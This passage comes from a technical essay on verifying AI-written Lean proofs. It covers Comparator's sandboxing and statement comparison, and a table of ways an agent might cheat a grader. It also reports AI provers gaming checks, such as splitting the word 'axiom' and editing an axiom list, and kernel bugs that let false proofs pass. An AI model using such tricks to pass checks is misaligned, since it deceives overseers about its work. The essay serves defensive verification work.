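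Rute's proposed extension of lean4checker would catch this by comparing the statement with a reference copy. He wanted it to be an official tool, and he wanted the developers to treat any false pass as seriously as a kernel bug. Two volunteer projects, SafeVerify and Robert Lewis's autograder, already made this comparison, but nobody had promised to maintain them as a standard. Later that year the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, wrote Comparator to support AIMO, a series of mathematics competitions for AI. The *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, which marks students' homework, now uses Comparator to confirm its verdicts.

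### How Comparator checks a solution

Take the theorem `test` from the start. The person who sets the problem writes its statement in a trusted file, `Challenge.lean`, with a placeholder for the proof:

```
theorem test (p q : Prop) : p → q → p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  sorry
```

The solver supplies `Solution.lean`, which repeats the statement and replaces `sorry` with a proof. A configuration file tells Comparator what to compare. This one follows the sample in the *Comparator* documentation, with `test` as the theorem:

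```
{
    "challenge_module": "Challenge",
    "solution_module": "Solution",
    "theorem_names": ["test"],
    "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
    "enable_nanoda": false
}
```

The first two entries name the files, and the third lists the theorems that the solution must prove. The solution may contain any number of other lemmas and definitions. The last entry controls whether nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, also checks the proof.

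Comparator then works through these steps:

1. It builds the challenge in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do to the rest of the computer. The build can read any file, but inside the project it can write only to the directory for compiled files.
2. A program called lean4export writes the compiled statements and proofs out as plain data. It runs in a sandbox that can't write to the project at all.
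3. Comparator builds and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It checks that the solution contains each listed theorem with the same statement, and that every definition the statement uses is the same in both exports.
5. It checks that the proofs use only the permitted axioms.
6. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel.

In Rute's example, the exported statement records which addition it uses. The challenge uses the library's addition and the solution uses the redefined one, so step 4 rejects the solution even though both statements look the same on screen. Step 4 would also have rejected DeepSeek's faulty proofs, because their theorems were missing.

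The export protects Comparator from the compiled files. Lean normally loads such a file straight into memory and follows the addresses inside it, which a sophisticated attacker could exploit. Comparator instead reads the exported data and checks its format. By the time the kernel replays the proof, none of the solver's code is running. The kernel runs in the same process as the rest of Comparator. The developers consider this safe because the worst outcome they expect is that a kernel bug lets a false proof through, which could also happen in a separate process.

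The documentation makes Comparator's guarantee conditional on six assumptions:

- The user controls or trusts everything that the challenge imports, along with the project's build settings.
- The user has not already compiled the solution or any other suspicious file in the same place.
- The sandbox program, landrun, and lean4export are installed.
- landrun works, and the solution doesn't exploit a bug to escape from it.
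- Lean's kernel is correct. With nanoda switched on, it is enough that one of the two kernels is correct.
- Comparator doesn't run under an account with special privileges.

It's easy to break the second assumption by accident. Someone who receives a proof will naturally open it in an editor to check it, and opening it can run code that alters the challenge file. Comparator would then compare the solution with the wrong statement.

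A scoring program that checks many submissions also needs to start each run from a clean copy. Comparator exports the challenge before it builds the solution, so a malicious solution can't change the statement during that run. But the build can write to the directory for compiled files and might leave something there that affects the next run. *Lean Eval* copies only the solver's proof files into a fresh workspace and ignores everything else in the submission, including any edited challenge.

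The fourth assumption also matters in practice, because landrun has a known weakness. The documentation recommends a command with an extra restriction to guard against this weakness, which it says Linux 7.1 will fix.

### Scoring attempts on open problems

Adamczewski and Bloom used Comparator to test AI agents on 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős problems, chose them from 652 unsolved ones. He included only problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. One is the conjecture about three consecutive powerful numbers that Mian and Siddique checked up to 10¹⁴.

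Open problems have no known answers to grade submissions against. Earlier benchmarks of unsolved problems required an object that a program could test, such as a particular graph or polynomial, but most research questions require a proof of a general statement. With Lean, an agent can try to prove or disprove any conjecture that someone can state formally.

Each attempt uses two isolated software environments, called containers, without network access. The model can run any command in the agent container, which has Lean, Mathlib, Python, a computer algebra system and a copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The other container holds an untouched copy of Lean and runs Comparator. Because the check runs in this separate container, the model can compile hostile or broken files in its own without violating Comparator's second assumption.

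Adamczewski and Bloom list the kinds of attack that this design should stop:

| What an agent might try | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Alter its own copy of Lean, Mathlib or the statement | Only the source text of its proof leaves the agent container |
| Run code during compilation to change the verdict | The build runs in a sandbox, and Comparator reaches its verdict outside it |
| Prove a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture | Comparison of the statements |
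| Redefine something the conjecture depends on | Comparison of the definitions |
| Add an axiom, leave a placeholder or use compiled evaluation | The list of permitted axioms |
| Keep a faulty proof from the kernel, for instance with `debug.skipKernelTC` | Replay |

The check still depends on the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox being correct, and at least one kernel bug has since let a false proof past Comparator. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges in a note that Lean surely has bugs, but predicts that false passes will be extremely rare and fairly easy to recognise. That is plausible for this benchmark, because mathematicians will study any claimed solution to a famous problem. The same reasoning does not apply to a training run, which produces far too many proofs for anyone to read.

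#### The results

Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

Astra's score was corrected for underestimated costs. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers metered its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. The researchers recalculated every cost and removed one success, a disproof of Problem 1 that had cost $405. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully fix the comparison, because Astra planned its work around an incorrect budget display.

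They also ran Astra with larger budgets and different setups, but these attempts don't count towards the score. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures. The total cost was more than $220,000, including about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
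| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is about sets of numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. In {1, 2, 4}, for example, the subsets have the sums 0 to 7, each once. Continuing to double gives a set of n numbers whose largest member is 2ⁿ⁻¹, or half of 2ⁿ. Other sets have a somewhat smaller largest member, and Erdős asked in 1931 whether the largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works, and Comparator could confirm the result before any mathematician understood why it was true. The proof doesn't show how large n has to be for a given fraction, and Bloom found the argument easier to understand after restating it geometrically.

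By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark page that accompanies Adamczewski and Bloom's paper. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

A failed attempt is harder to interpret than a pass. The model may have found a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, particularly if the argument used results that Mathlib lacks. Epoch AI gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model resolved in an 18-page proof. The later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove one deep result that the original proof could cite.

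### Faster checkers

Comparator's thoroughness takes time. Axiom Math, a company that builds AI provers, runs a cloud service called AXLE with a much faster tool, `verify_proof`. It also takes a trusted statement and a candidate proof, and it rejects placeholders, extra axioms and altered statements. Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, compared it with SafeVerify and Comparator on 1,000 requests from the service's users. (Jimmy Xin of Axiom Math is not the Huajian Xin who worked on DeepSeek's provers.)

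| Checker | Median time | Average time | Reached a verdict within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_proof` | 0.97 s | 9.2 s | 100% |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 37 s | 99.9% |
| Comparator | 95.7 s | 151 s | 93.8% |

`verify_proof` is 99 times as fast as Comparator by the median and about 16 times as fast by the average. The averages, calculated here from the reported totals, are a better guide to how long a large run will take. lean4checker, part of Lean since version 4.28.0, was not in the comparison because it has no target statement to compare a proof with.

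SafeVerify comes between the other two in strictness. According to its documentation, it replays two compiled files, the target and the submission, but not the files they import. In the discussion of Rute's proposal, Carneiro pointed out that someone who controlled an imported file could put anything in it. GasStationManager replied that the websites using SafeVerify accept only a single file, so there is nothing else to import. SafeVerify also has no sandbox, so the user has to compile the submission safely first.

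`verify_proof` and Comparator agreed on all 938 requests for which Comparator reached a verdict. SafeVerify disagreed with `verify_proof` on 7 of 999, each time rejecting a proof that the other two tools accepted. The files in these cases contained private definitions. Lean adds the file's name to the internal name of a private definition, so the same definition has different names in the target and the submission, and SafeVerify reports it as missing.

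The 99.3% agreement rate understates this problem because most candidates were plainly wrong, and all three tools are good at rejecting those. Of the 58 proofs that both `verify_proof` and Comparator accepted, SafeVerify rejected 7 (12%).

The perfect agreement with Comparator is also limited evidence because the number of accepted proofs is small. If 5% of the proofs that `verify_proof` accepts were false, a sample of 58 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no false proofs. The requests also came from users who had no reason to attack the tool.

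#### What verify_proof does not catch

According to Axiom Math's documentation, `verify_proof` trusts Lean's environment "in the interest of scalability". It assumes that the kernel checked every theorem there in the normal way, and it doesn't replay any of them. It can therefore accept an unchecked theorem added by a metaprogram. In an example that Xin and colleagues took from lean4checker's test suite, a file adds a false theorem with the kernel's check turned off. `verify_proof` accepts the file, while a tool that replays the theorem rejects it.

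Axiom Math calls this "a known limitation that we don't expect to address" and refers users with untrusted code to stricter tools. Replay takes up much of SafeVerify's and Comparator's running time, so adding it would remove much of the tool's speed advantage. Xin and colleagues add that they haven't seen the problem in real requests.

Their argument is weaker for training, which they name as one of the service's main uses. They warn that a checker that accepts placeholders or extra axioms would teach a model to game its reward. A checker that accepts unchecked theorems would do the same. They also report that agents have already written metaprograms to get around a check. On *FormalQualBench*, one submission assembled the word `axiom` from two pieces during compilation, so the word never appeared in the source. The axiom check in `verify_proof` catches this, but an agent that can write such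 code is close to being able to add a theorem without the kernel checking it.

### When a fast check is enough

A search can run the fast check on every candidate and the strict one only on those that pass. Suppose the fast check takes an average of F seconds, the strict check takes S seconds, and the fast check accepts a share a of the candidates. The average time per candidate is then

F + a × S

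instead of S. In the comparison above, F was 9.2, S was 151 and a was 5.8%, which gives about 18 seconds, an eighth of the time for running Comparator on everything. This assumes that accepted proofs take Comparator about as long as the rest. They may well be quicker, since `verify_proof` had already rejected at least 61 of the 62 candidates on which Comparator ran out of time.

Running a fast check first gives the same final results as the strict check alone, provided the fast check never rejects a proof that the strict one would accept. A fast check that is too lenient only wastes some time, but correct proofs that it wrongly rejects never reach the strict check. SafeVerify would therefore be a poor filter for files with private definitions.

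The search must also continue if the strict check rejects a proof that the fast check accepted, since it might still find a correct one. A search that uses earlier verdicts to choose its next step, like Vamshi and Yang's, should wait for the strict verdict before it raises a plan's score. Otherwise, it may use the rest of its budget on variations of the same false proof.

In training, a strict check at the end comes too late, as DeepSeek's case showed. The safest arrangement is to run the strict check on every proof that passes the fast one before giving the reward. This saves less time than it does in a search, because developers prefer to train on problems that the model solves fairly often. If half the candidates pass the fast check, the average time is about 85 seconds per candidate, compared with 151 for Comparator alone.

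In the discussion of Rute's proposal, Chris Bailey objected that replaying everything would be too slow for a training loop. If the full check ran only every night or every week, as Rute suggested, any disagreement with the fast check would reveal either a bug or a trick that the model had learned. If a share f of the accepted proofs is false and the full check examines k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false proof is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With 1% false proofs, 300 checks give a 95% chance. Sampling takes little compute, but it can miss a trick while it is still rare, and the developers would have to return to an earlier version of the model once they found it.

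Checking time matters little when each attempt takes hours. The two successful attempts in the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark run took 15 and 16 hours, so even a check of several minutes would have added little. The agent could compile drafts in its own container without limit, but only Comparator's verdict counted.

### What a matching statement leaves open

Comparator establishes that the solution proves the statement in the challenge file, but that statement may not match the original problem. For FrontierMath Erdős, 50 of the 68 statements came from Google DeepMind's public collection, Formal Conjectures. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked them against the original problems. Epoch AI cautioned that its team are not Lean experts and that errors might remain. It was looking for specialists to review the statements.

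A match guarantees even less when the solver has to supply part of the statement. Some problems require an answer as well as a proof, so the challenge contains an unfinished definition for the solver to complete. Comparator can check that definition's name, type and axioms, but not whether it answers the question. In an example from the *Comparator* documentation, the solver has to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by defining a proposition called `ChallengeSolution` and proving that it is equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended answer is `True` or `False`, but the solver can define `ChallengeSolution` as the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof is then trivial, and Comparator accepts it. The developers therefore require a separate review of every such solution, possibly by a person. `verify_proof` has the same limitation. Axiom Math notes that what counts as a proper closed-form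 answer is partly a philosophical question that Lean can't settle.

Adamczewski and Bloom avoided unfinished definitions altogether. For example, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. The statement in Formal Conjectures left the number for the solver to fill in, so Adamczewski and Bloom replaced it with three conjectures, one for each value. An agent can prove or disprove any of them, but it can't choose the form of the answer.

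## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture and other kernel bugs

Comparator's verdict depends on the kernel that replays the proof. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean project containing an apparent proof that the Collatz conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, is false. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

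Kumar had produced the proof with help from AI. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Nanoda, the independent kernel that Comparator can run as a second check, also accepted it. But the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, and the copy of nanoda was a week out of date.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described the response in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026). The developers pushed a fix one hour after the report, Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and the developers released the corrected version the same day. The release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) in the Lean Language Reference, warn that someone could exploit the bug even when Comparator was in use.

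### The missing check

The bug was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type is nested if it appears inside another type in its own definition. A tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees is a harmless example:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node (children : List Tree)
```

To check such a definition, the kernel removes the nesting. It generates an auxiliary type that replaces "list of trees" and checks the two types together, as if the author had written both.

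`List` takes the type of its elements as a parameter, which appears in its constructors. Some types have a phantom parameter, which appears in none of their constructors. For example, a programmer might define a type for amounts of money with the currency as a parameter. Each amount stores only a number, but the parameter prevents anyone from adding euros to dollars by mistake.

When the kernel generated the auxiliary type for a nested type with a phantom parameter, it dropped the expression the author had supplied for that parameter. It then checked the auxiliary type but not the dropped expression. An author could therefore supply an expression with a type error and use it to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`. The fix makes the kernel check these expressions too.

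Ordinary source code could not trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks the same expressions and reports the error. Triggering it required a metaprogram that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Comparator's sandbox and export don't help, because the faulty definition is exported as plain data and the kernel makes the same mistake when it replays the proof.

De Moura classified this as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's logic. The developers could therefore fix it by adding a check, without changing the rules of the logic.

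Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, asked a broader question in the title of his Machine Logic blog post, *Why is it all in the kernel?* He pointed out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and that another could turn up at any time. His question applies to this bug because rewriting a nested type is complicated, and a kernel is supposed to be small.

### Why an outdated nanoda accepted the proof

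Chris Bailey's nanoda checked the expression that the official kernel skipped, but it had a different bug in how it handled projections. A projection takes one component out of a structure, such as the first half of a pair, and records the name of the structure's type. The old nanoda didn't verify that name. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and the fix came a week before Gopinathan's report.

Kumar's proof combined the two bugs by putting an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the place that the official kernel didn't check. The official kernel's bug made this unusually easy because it allowed any expression there, including one that triggered a bug in another kernel. A single proof can't always exploit two unrelated bugs this way.

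Two bugs in separate programs came to light within about a week, and de Moura passed on two explanations for the timing. Kumar believed it was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that models had become strong enough to find such bugs, so the discoveries naturally came close together.

Breitner's explanation fits the other discoveries of that summer, but it doesn't explain how both bugs ended up in the same proof. A model would have known where to look if it had read the report or could test its drafts against the old nanoda. Without a record of how the model worked, nobody can tell which happened.

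The current version of nanoda rejects the proof, so anyone who ran it as a second kernel and kept it up to date would have caught the false proof. The developers advised users who check malicious proofs to upgrade both programs.

### Other Lean kernel bugs in 2026

Three days before Kumar's publication, the developers had fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel failed to reject free variables in opaque declarations. A free variable is a reference to something that exists only temporarily, such as an assumption in the middle of a proof. An opaque declaration is one whose value the rest of the file can't unfold. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a metaprogram in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug. Such a metaprogram already has cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not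 affect Comparator, because none of the solver's code is running when Comparator replays the proof.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes in the next release, five of which fix definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Two of the five, Kumar's and one other, affected Comparator when it ran without a second kernel. In the other bug, the kernel didn't recognise some universe levels that could turn out to be `Prop`, the level of propositions. Most of the remaining changes add checks as a precaution.

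In September, the developers fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of `False`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported them after testing Lean with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes all three.

The first bug was in how the kernel cached earlier comparisons. The kernel constantly has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. To save time, it grouped expressions it had found equal. If it had matched a with b and b with c, it would treat a and c as equal without comparing them. But the kernel's test misses some true equalities, so a direct comparison of a and c might have failed. The kernel's answer could therefore depend on which comparisons it had made before. A crafted input used this to make the kernel generate inconsistent rules for recursion on an inductive type, from which one could derive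 `False`. The kernel now caches only the exact pairs it has compared.

The second bug let an author extract data from a proof. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal. One proof that an even number exists might use 2 and another might use 4. If a function could extract the number from each proof, 2 and 4 would have to be equal. The kernel normally forbids this, but it must first check whether a type is a proposition. When that computation got stuck, the kernel treated the type as if it were not a proposition and skipped the rule, when it should have rejected the expression.

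The third bug was in the Lean runtime, the code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs, including the official kernel. The runtime counts the references to each object so that it can free the memory when none are left. The counter had 32 bits, so it wrapped around after about 4.3 billion references. On a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, someone could use this to make the kernel read memory that the runtime had already freed, and so build a proof of `False`. The counter now stops at its maximum instead of wrapping around.

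| Flaw | Fixed in | Did it affect Comparator? | Other kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free variables in opaque declarations | 4.32.1 | no | the bug needs code in the kernel's own process |
| Unchecked phantom parameter | 4.32.2 | yes | current nanoda rejects the proof; lean4lean had the same bug |
| Unrecognised propositional level | 4.33.0 | yes | nanoda catches it |
| Remembered comparisons | 4.34.0 | probably | nanoda and lean-inductive-models caught both known exploits |
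| Data taken out of a proof | 4.34.0 | probably, even with nanoda on | nanoda accepted the false proof; the developers believe lean4lean lacks the bug |
| Overflowing reference counter | 4.34.0 | possibly | kernels that don't use the Lean runtime were safe |

The 4.34.0 notes don't list Comparator's exposure, so the last three entries in that column are inferences. The first two of those bugs were in the kernel that Comparator uses for replay. Other kernels could check the false proofs, so the proofs evidently remained intact when exported.

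Arithmetic is another weak point, because a fault there can lead the kernel to certify a wrong calculation. Lean had an arithmetic soundness bug in 2022. Lean 4.34.0 also began requiring a recent version of GMP, an outside library for calculating with large numbers, because bugs in older GMP releases could make Lean's results unsound in rare cases. Even separately written kernels could share such a bug if they used the same library.

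### Kernel bugs in Rocq

Rocq's kernel has had bugs too. Claude Opus 4.6 helped find seven, and another was found in August. Comparator and nanoda don't work with Rocq, and `rocqchk` is not an independent kernel.

The August bug undermines the advice to look for disabled checks in the output of `Print Assumptions`. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes it in the entry *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* (2026). A file can turn off the universe check inside a module, a named part of the file, and Rocq is supposed to turn the check back on when the module ends. Rocq restores the main setting, but the part of the kernel that compares universe levels keeps its own copy, which stays off. The rest of the file can then prove `False`.

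For such a proof, `Print Assumptions` lists nothing, and the command that reports the status of the universe check shows it as on. The entry from 24 August lists no fix. Until there is one, there is good reason for a scoring program to ban the command that disables the check, despite the weaknesses of word bans.

### Bugs outside the kernel

A runtime bug can also produce a false theorem even when the kernel is correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a proof of the theorem that is only a few lines long and has Lean's blue check marks. The security company found the underlying bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

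The bug was in a function that extracts part of a string. When the function is called to extract one byte at an extremely high position, its definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string. Lean could prove the first result from the definition and the second with `native_decide`. Together, these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from that contradiction.

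The developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 have the bug. A scorer that permits only the three standard axioms was never at risk, since it rejects proofs that use `native_decide`.

*Who watches the watchers*, a post on Gopinathan's blog, describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing any compressed data under a gigabyte restores the original. Over a weekend, a Claude agent ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs. It found no bug in the code the proofs covered, but it found a memory error in the Lean runtime and an input that could make the program fail in a part that had no specification. The proof of correctness assumed the runtime worked, as every proof about a compiled Lean program does.

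### When a second kernel helps

How much a second kernel helps depends on whether its bugs differ from those of the first.

Suppose two kernels each have a 10% chance of containing an exploitable bug. If the chances are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are vulnerable. If half of each kernel's risk comes from something they share, such as a common design, that chance rises to about 5%, because a shared bug affects both. The numbers are invented, but they show that a second kernel can lose much of its value without being an exact copy of the first.

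lean4lean, which Carneiro wrote in Lean, is close to the first in this respect. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes it as part of an effort to prove properties of the kernel, which led to the discovery and repair of one soundness bug. For that purpose it makes sense to follow the official code closely. But because lean4lean copied the official treatment of inductive types, it inherited the bug that Kumar exploited. It also runs on the Lean runtime, so an overflowing counter could probably have affected it as well.

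nanoda is more independent, and it caught several of the bugs in the table. Yet it accepted the false proof that took data out of a proof, although it has a different author and is in a different language. Anyone who ran Comparator with nanoda switched on would probably have seen two approvals for that proof. lean4lean, the closer relative of the official kernel, is the one that the developers believe would have rejected it. So the degree of independence on paper doesn't reliably predict which kernel will catch a particular bug, and there is some benefit in running both.

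The test also needs current versions. A benchmark that stays on one Lean version for years to keep scores comparable also keeps that version's kernel bugs. The scorer could leave the proofs in the old version and check the exported data with an up-to-date version of nanoda.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, runs kernels on a common set of proofs. In February 2026, Breitner reported in Rute's forum discussion that it had five checkers. Three of them (the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean) were complete. By 28 November it had 36 entries, including ones written in COBOL, Fortran and TeX.

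The Arena tests kernels on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Another 30 tests cover unusual cases where a kernel may either accept or reject the proof. A kernel can decline a test, for instance if it lacks a feature, and the Arena counts crashes and timeouts as declined. It ranks kernels first by how many invalid proofs they accept, because those errors make a kernel unsound.

| Kernel | Invalid proofs rejected, of 97 | Valid proofs accepted, of 150 | Processor time for Mathlib |
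|---|---|---|---|
| official, 4.35.0 | 97 | 150 | 33.7 min |
| nanoda | 97 | 148 (2 declined) | 16.0 min |
| lean4lean | 97 | 143 (7 wrongly rejected) | 40.3 min |
| kiota | 95 (2 declined) | 147 (3 declined) | 36.8 min |
| nano-lean | 97 | 150 | 63 s |

Checking proofs with a second kernel now takes little time compared with compiling them. For a library as large as Mathlib, nanoda adds a little less than half of the official kernel's time, and nano-lean adds about 3%.

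Nine of the 36 entries accept at least one invalid proof. The other 27 accept none, but only 15 of them reject all 97, and 12 decline some.

There are also fewer independent checkers than entries. Some entries are versions of the same program, such as the official kernel's release and its nightly build. Kiota's author describes it as written from scratch and "Not a nanoda fork", which suggests that at least one other entry descends from nanoda. The page on lean4lean calls it "not really an independent implementation".

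Kernels by different authors make some of the same mistakes. The nine faulty entries wrongly accept invalid proofs 29 times, and 16 of those errors occur in five tests with "nested" in their names. Six of the nine accept the same invalid proof. Nested inductive types appear to be hard for every kernel author, so errors in handling them may not be independent.

A perfect score mainly shows that a kernel doesn't repeat known errors. The tests are public, so developers can fix their kernels until they pass. In February, Breitner wrote that the three complete kernels passed the tests, though not all at the same time. The bugs behind the Collatz proof were discovered only months later.

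A scorer also needs a rule for when kernels disagree. Requiring every kernel to accept a proof is the safest rule against false proofs, but it rejects a valid proof whenever one kernel has a fault. If lean4lean were one of the kernels, the scorer would fail to accept seven of the Arena's valid tests, including a 1.5 GB file called `navier-stokes-euler`. For training, it would be reasonable to withhold the reward when kernels disagree and save the proof for someone to examine, since at least one kernel is wrong or incomplete.

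### Deliberate tests and unprompted exploits

In most of these cases, people were looking for bugs or knowingly used one. Selsam's team tested Lean with adversarial inputs, and Trail of Bits was reviewing code. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that Kumar used his bug "cheekily" when launching his company, which works with Candle, a proof checker that has itself been proved correct. His disproof is therefore weak evidence about what a model does when simply asked to prove a theorem.

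None of these reports describes a prover that exploited a kernel bug without being prompted to while working on an ordinary problem. The evidence for unprompted exploitation comes from targets that are easier to exploit than the kernel. DeepSeek's small model learned to use a bug that hid a warning, one submission to *FormalQualBench* assembled the banned word `axiom` from two pieces, and an agent in the MIP* = RE project edited the list of expected axioms. DeepSeek's case is the closest to a kernel exploit because the flaw was in Lean itself, but ordinary tactics could trigger it.

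The kernel bugs are much harder to trigger by accident. Triggering Kumar's and Hulin's took a metaprogram, and according to the developers, all three of Selsam's needed a deliberately constructed input. A model that writes only normal tactic proofs is unlikely to trigger any of them, so training would have no exploit to reinforce.

That is less reassuring when agents write metaprograms and can search for information. After the bug with remembered comparisons was reported on Lean's issue tracker, an OpenAI agent used it to write two different exploits. The agent had a bug report to start from and presumably instructions to attack. But fixed bugs are public, and a training run that uses an old version of Lean is still vulnerable to them. The reward gives an agent that knows about such a bug a reason to use it.

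In the LessWrong post, the author bets someone named Thomas that within a year a false proof of this kind will survive both human and AI scrutiny. According to the post, anyone who reviewed the proof in Kumar's case could find the cheat, and so could Claude, but most proofs in a training run get no such review.

Developers who keep the exported proofs from training can check them for past exploits whenever a kernel bug is fixed. They can replay the proofs through the corrected kernel and investigate only those it newly rejects.

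## Theorem statements that do not say what was meant

Even a kernel without bugs accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement. A misformalization is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal claim it is supposed to express. Many misformalizations come from Lean conventions that differ from those in textbooks.

### A convention that reverses a claim

Lean's functions must return a value for every input, so its library defines a value where a textbook would leave the result undefined. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does taking the square root of a negative number. On natural numbers, which have no negatives, 2 − 3 is 0.

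FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 problems, includes a school exercise about two sets. M contains the numbers a² + 1 and N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The claim is that N contains all of M and at least one more number. The Lean version looks like a direct translation:

```
theorem quantitative_reasoning_zh_blue_41 :
  {x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
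  {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5} := by
  sorry
```

The symbol `ℕ` makes every number here a natural number, so the subtraction stops at 0:

| b | b² − 4b + 5 on paper | b² − 4b + 5 in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 17 | 17 |

M is the set {2, 5, 10, 17, ...}. On paper, N contains all of these numbers and also 1. In Lean, N starts at 5 and lacks 2, so the formal claim that M is contained in N is false and its reverse is true.

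Division by zero can also change what a theorem states. One exercise is to prove that (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)² is at most (1a₁² + … + naₙ²)(b₁²/1 + … + bₙ²/n). The Lean version numbers the terms from 0 instead of 1. For n = 1, the right side becomes (0 × a₀²)(b₀²/0), which Lean evaluates to 0. The formal inequality is then (a₀b₀)² ≤ 0, which is false when a₀ and b₀ are both 1.

### Hypotheses that cannot all hold

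A vacuous theorem has the opposite effect on a score, because anyone who finds the contradiction in its hypotheses can prove it at once. CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, once contained such a theorem. The original is a hard olympiad problem about an endless sequence W of the letters a and b that repeats every N places, where N is the smallest such period and is larger than 2ⁿ. An early Lean version expressed "smallest" like this:

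```
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

Under this hypothesis, W does not repeat with any period N′ smaller than N. But N′ can be 0, and every sequence repeats with period 0, because shifting it by 0 places changes nothing. Since N is larger than 0, the hypothesis is contradictory. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* prints a model's proof that derives `False` from it in a few lines, without addressing the combinatorics. Requiring N′ to be positive removes the contradiction, and CombiBench's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

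Zero causes the same problem in another FormalMath theorem. The original problem assumes that for every positive n, the sum of a_d over all divisors d of n is 2ⁿ. The Lean version omits the condition that n is positive. Lean's library defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so for n = 0 the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies 0 = 1, which makes the theorem vacuous.

### An audit of five benchmarks

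Most of these examples come from *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, an audit by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman published in June 2026. It covers 13 published versions of miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Together they contain 10,318 problems, counting a problem once for each version it appears in.

Some programs search each theorem statement for known hazards. When one finds a subtraction a − b on natural numbers, for example, it uses simple tactics to try to prove from the hypotheses that b is at most a, and reports a finding only if they fail. Other programs try small values that might refute the theorem, or try to derive `False` from its hypotheses.

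| What the program found | Findings |
|---|---|
| Division that might be by zero | 1,518 |
| Subtraction on natural numbers that might stop at 0 | 796 |
| A function such as a square root or logarithm that might be outside its normal range | 540 |
| Whole-number division, which rounds (1/4 becomes 0) | 538 |
| An added axiom | 199 |
| A counterexample to the theorem | 79 |

The total, including some smaller categories, is 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, since a possible division by zero may not affect the meaning. In 398 cases the programs certified a definite defect, such as a counterexample, contradictory hypotheses or an added axiom.

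| Dataset | Problems | Findings | Certified defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
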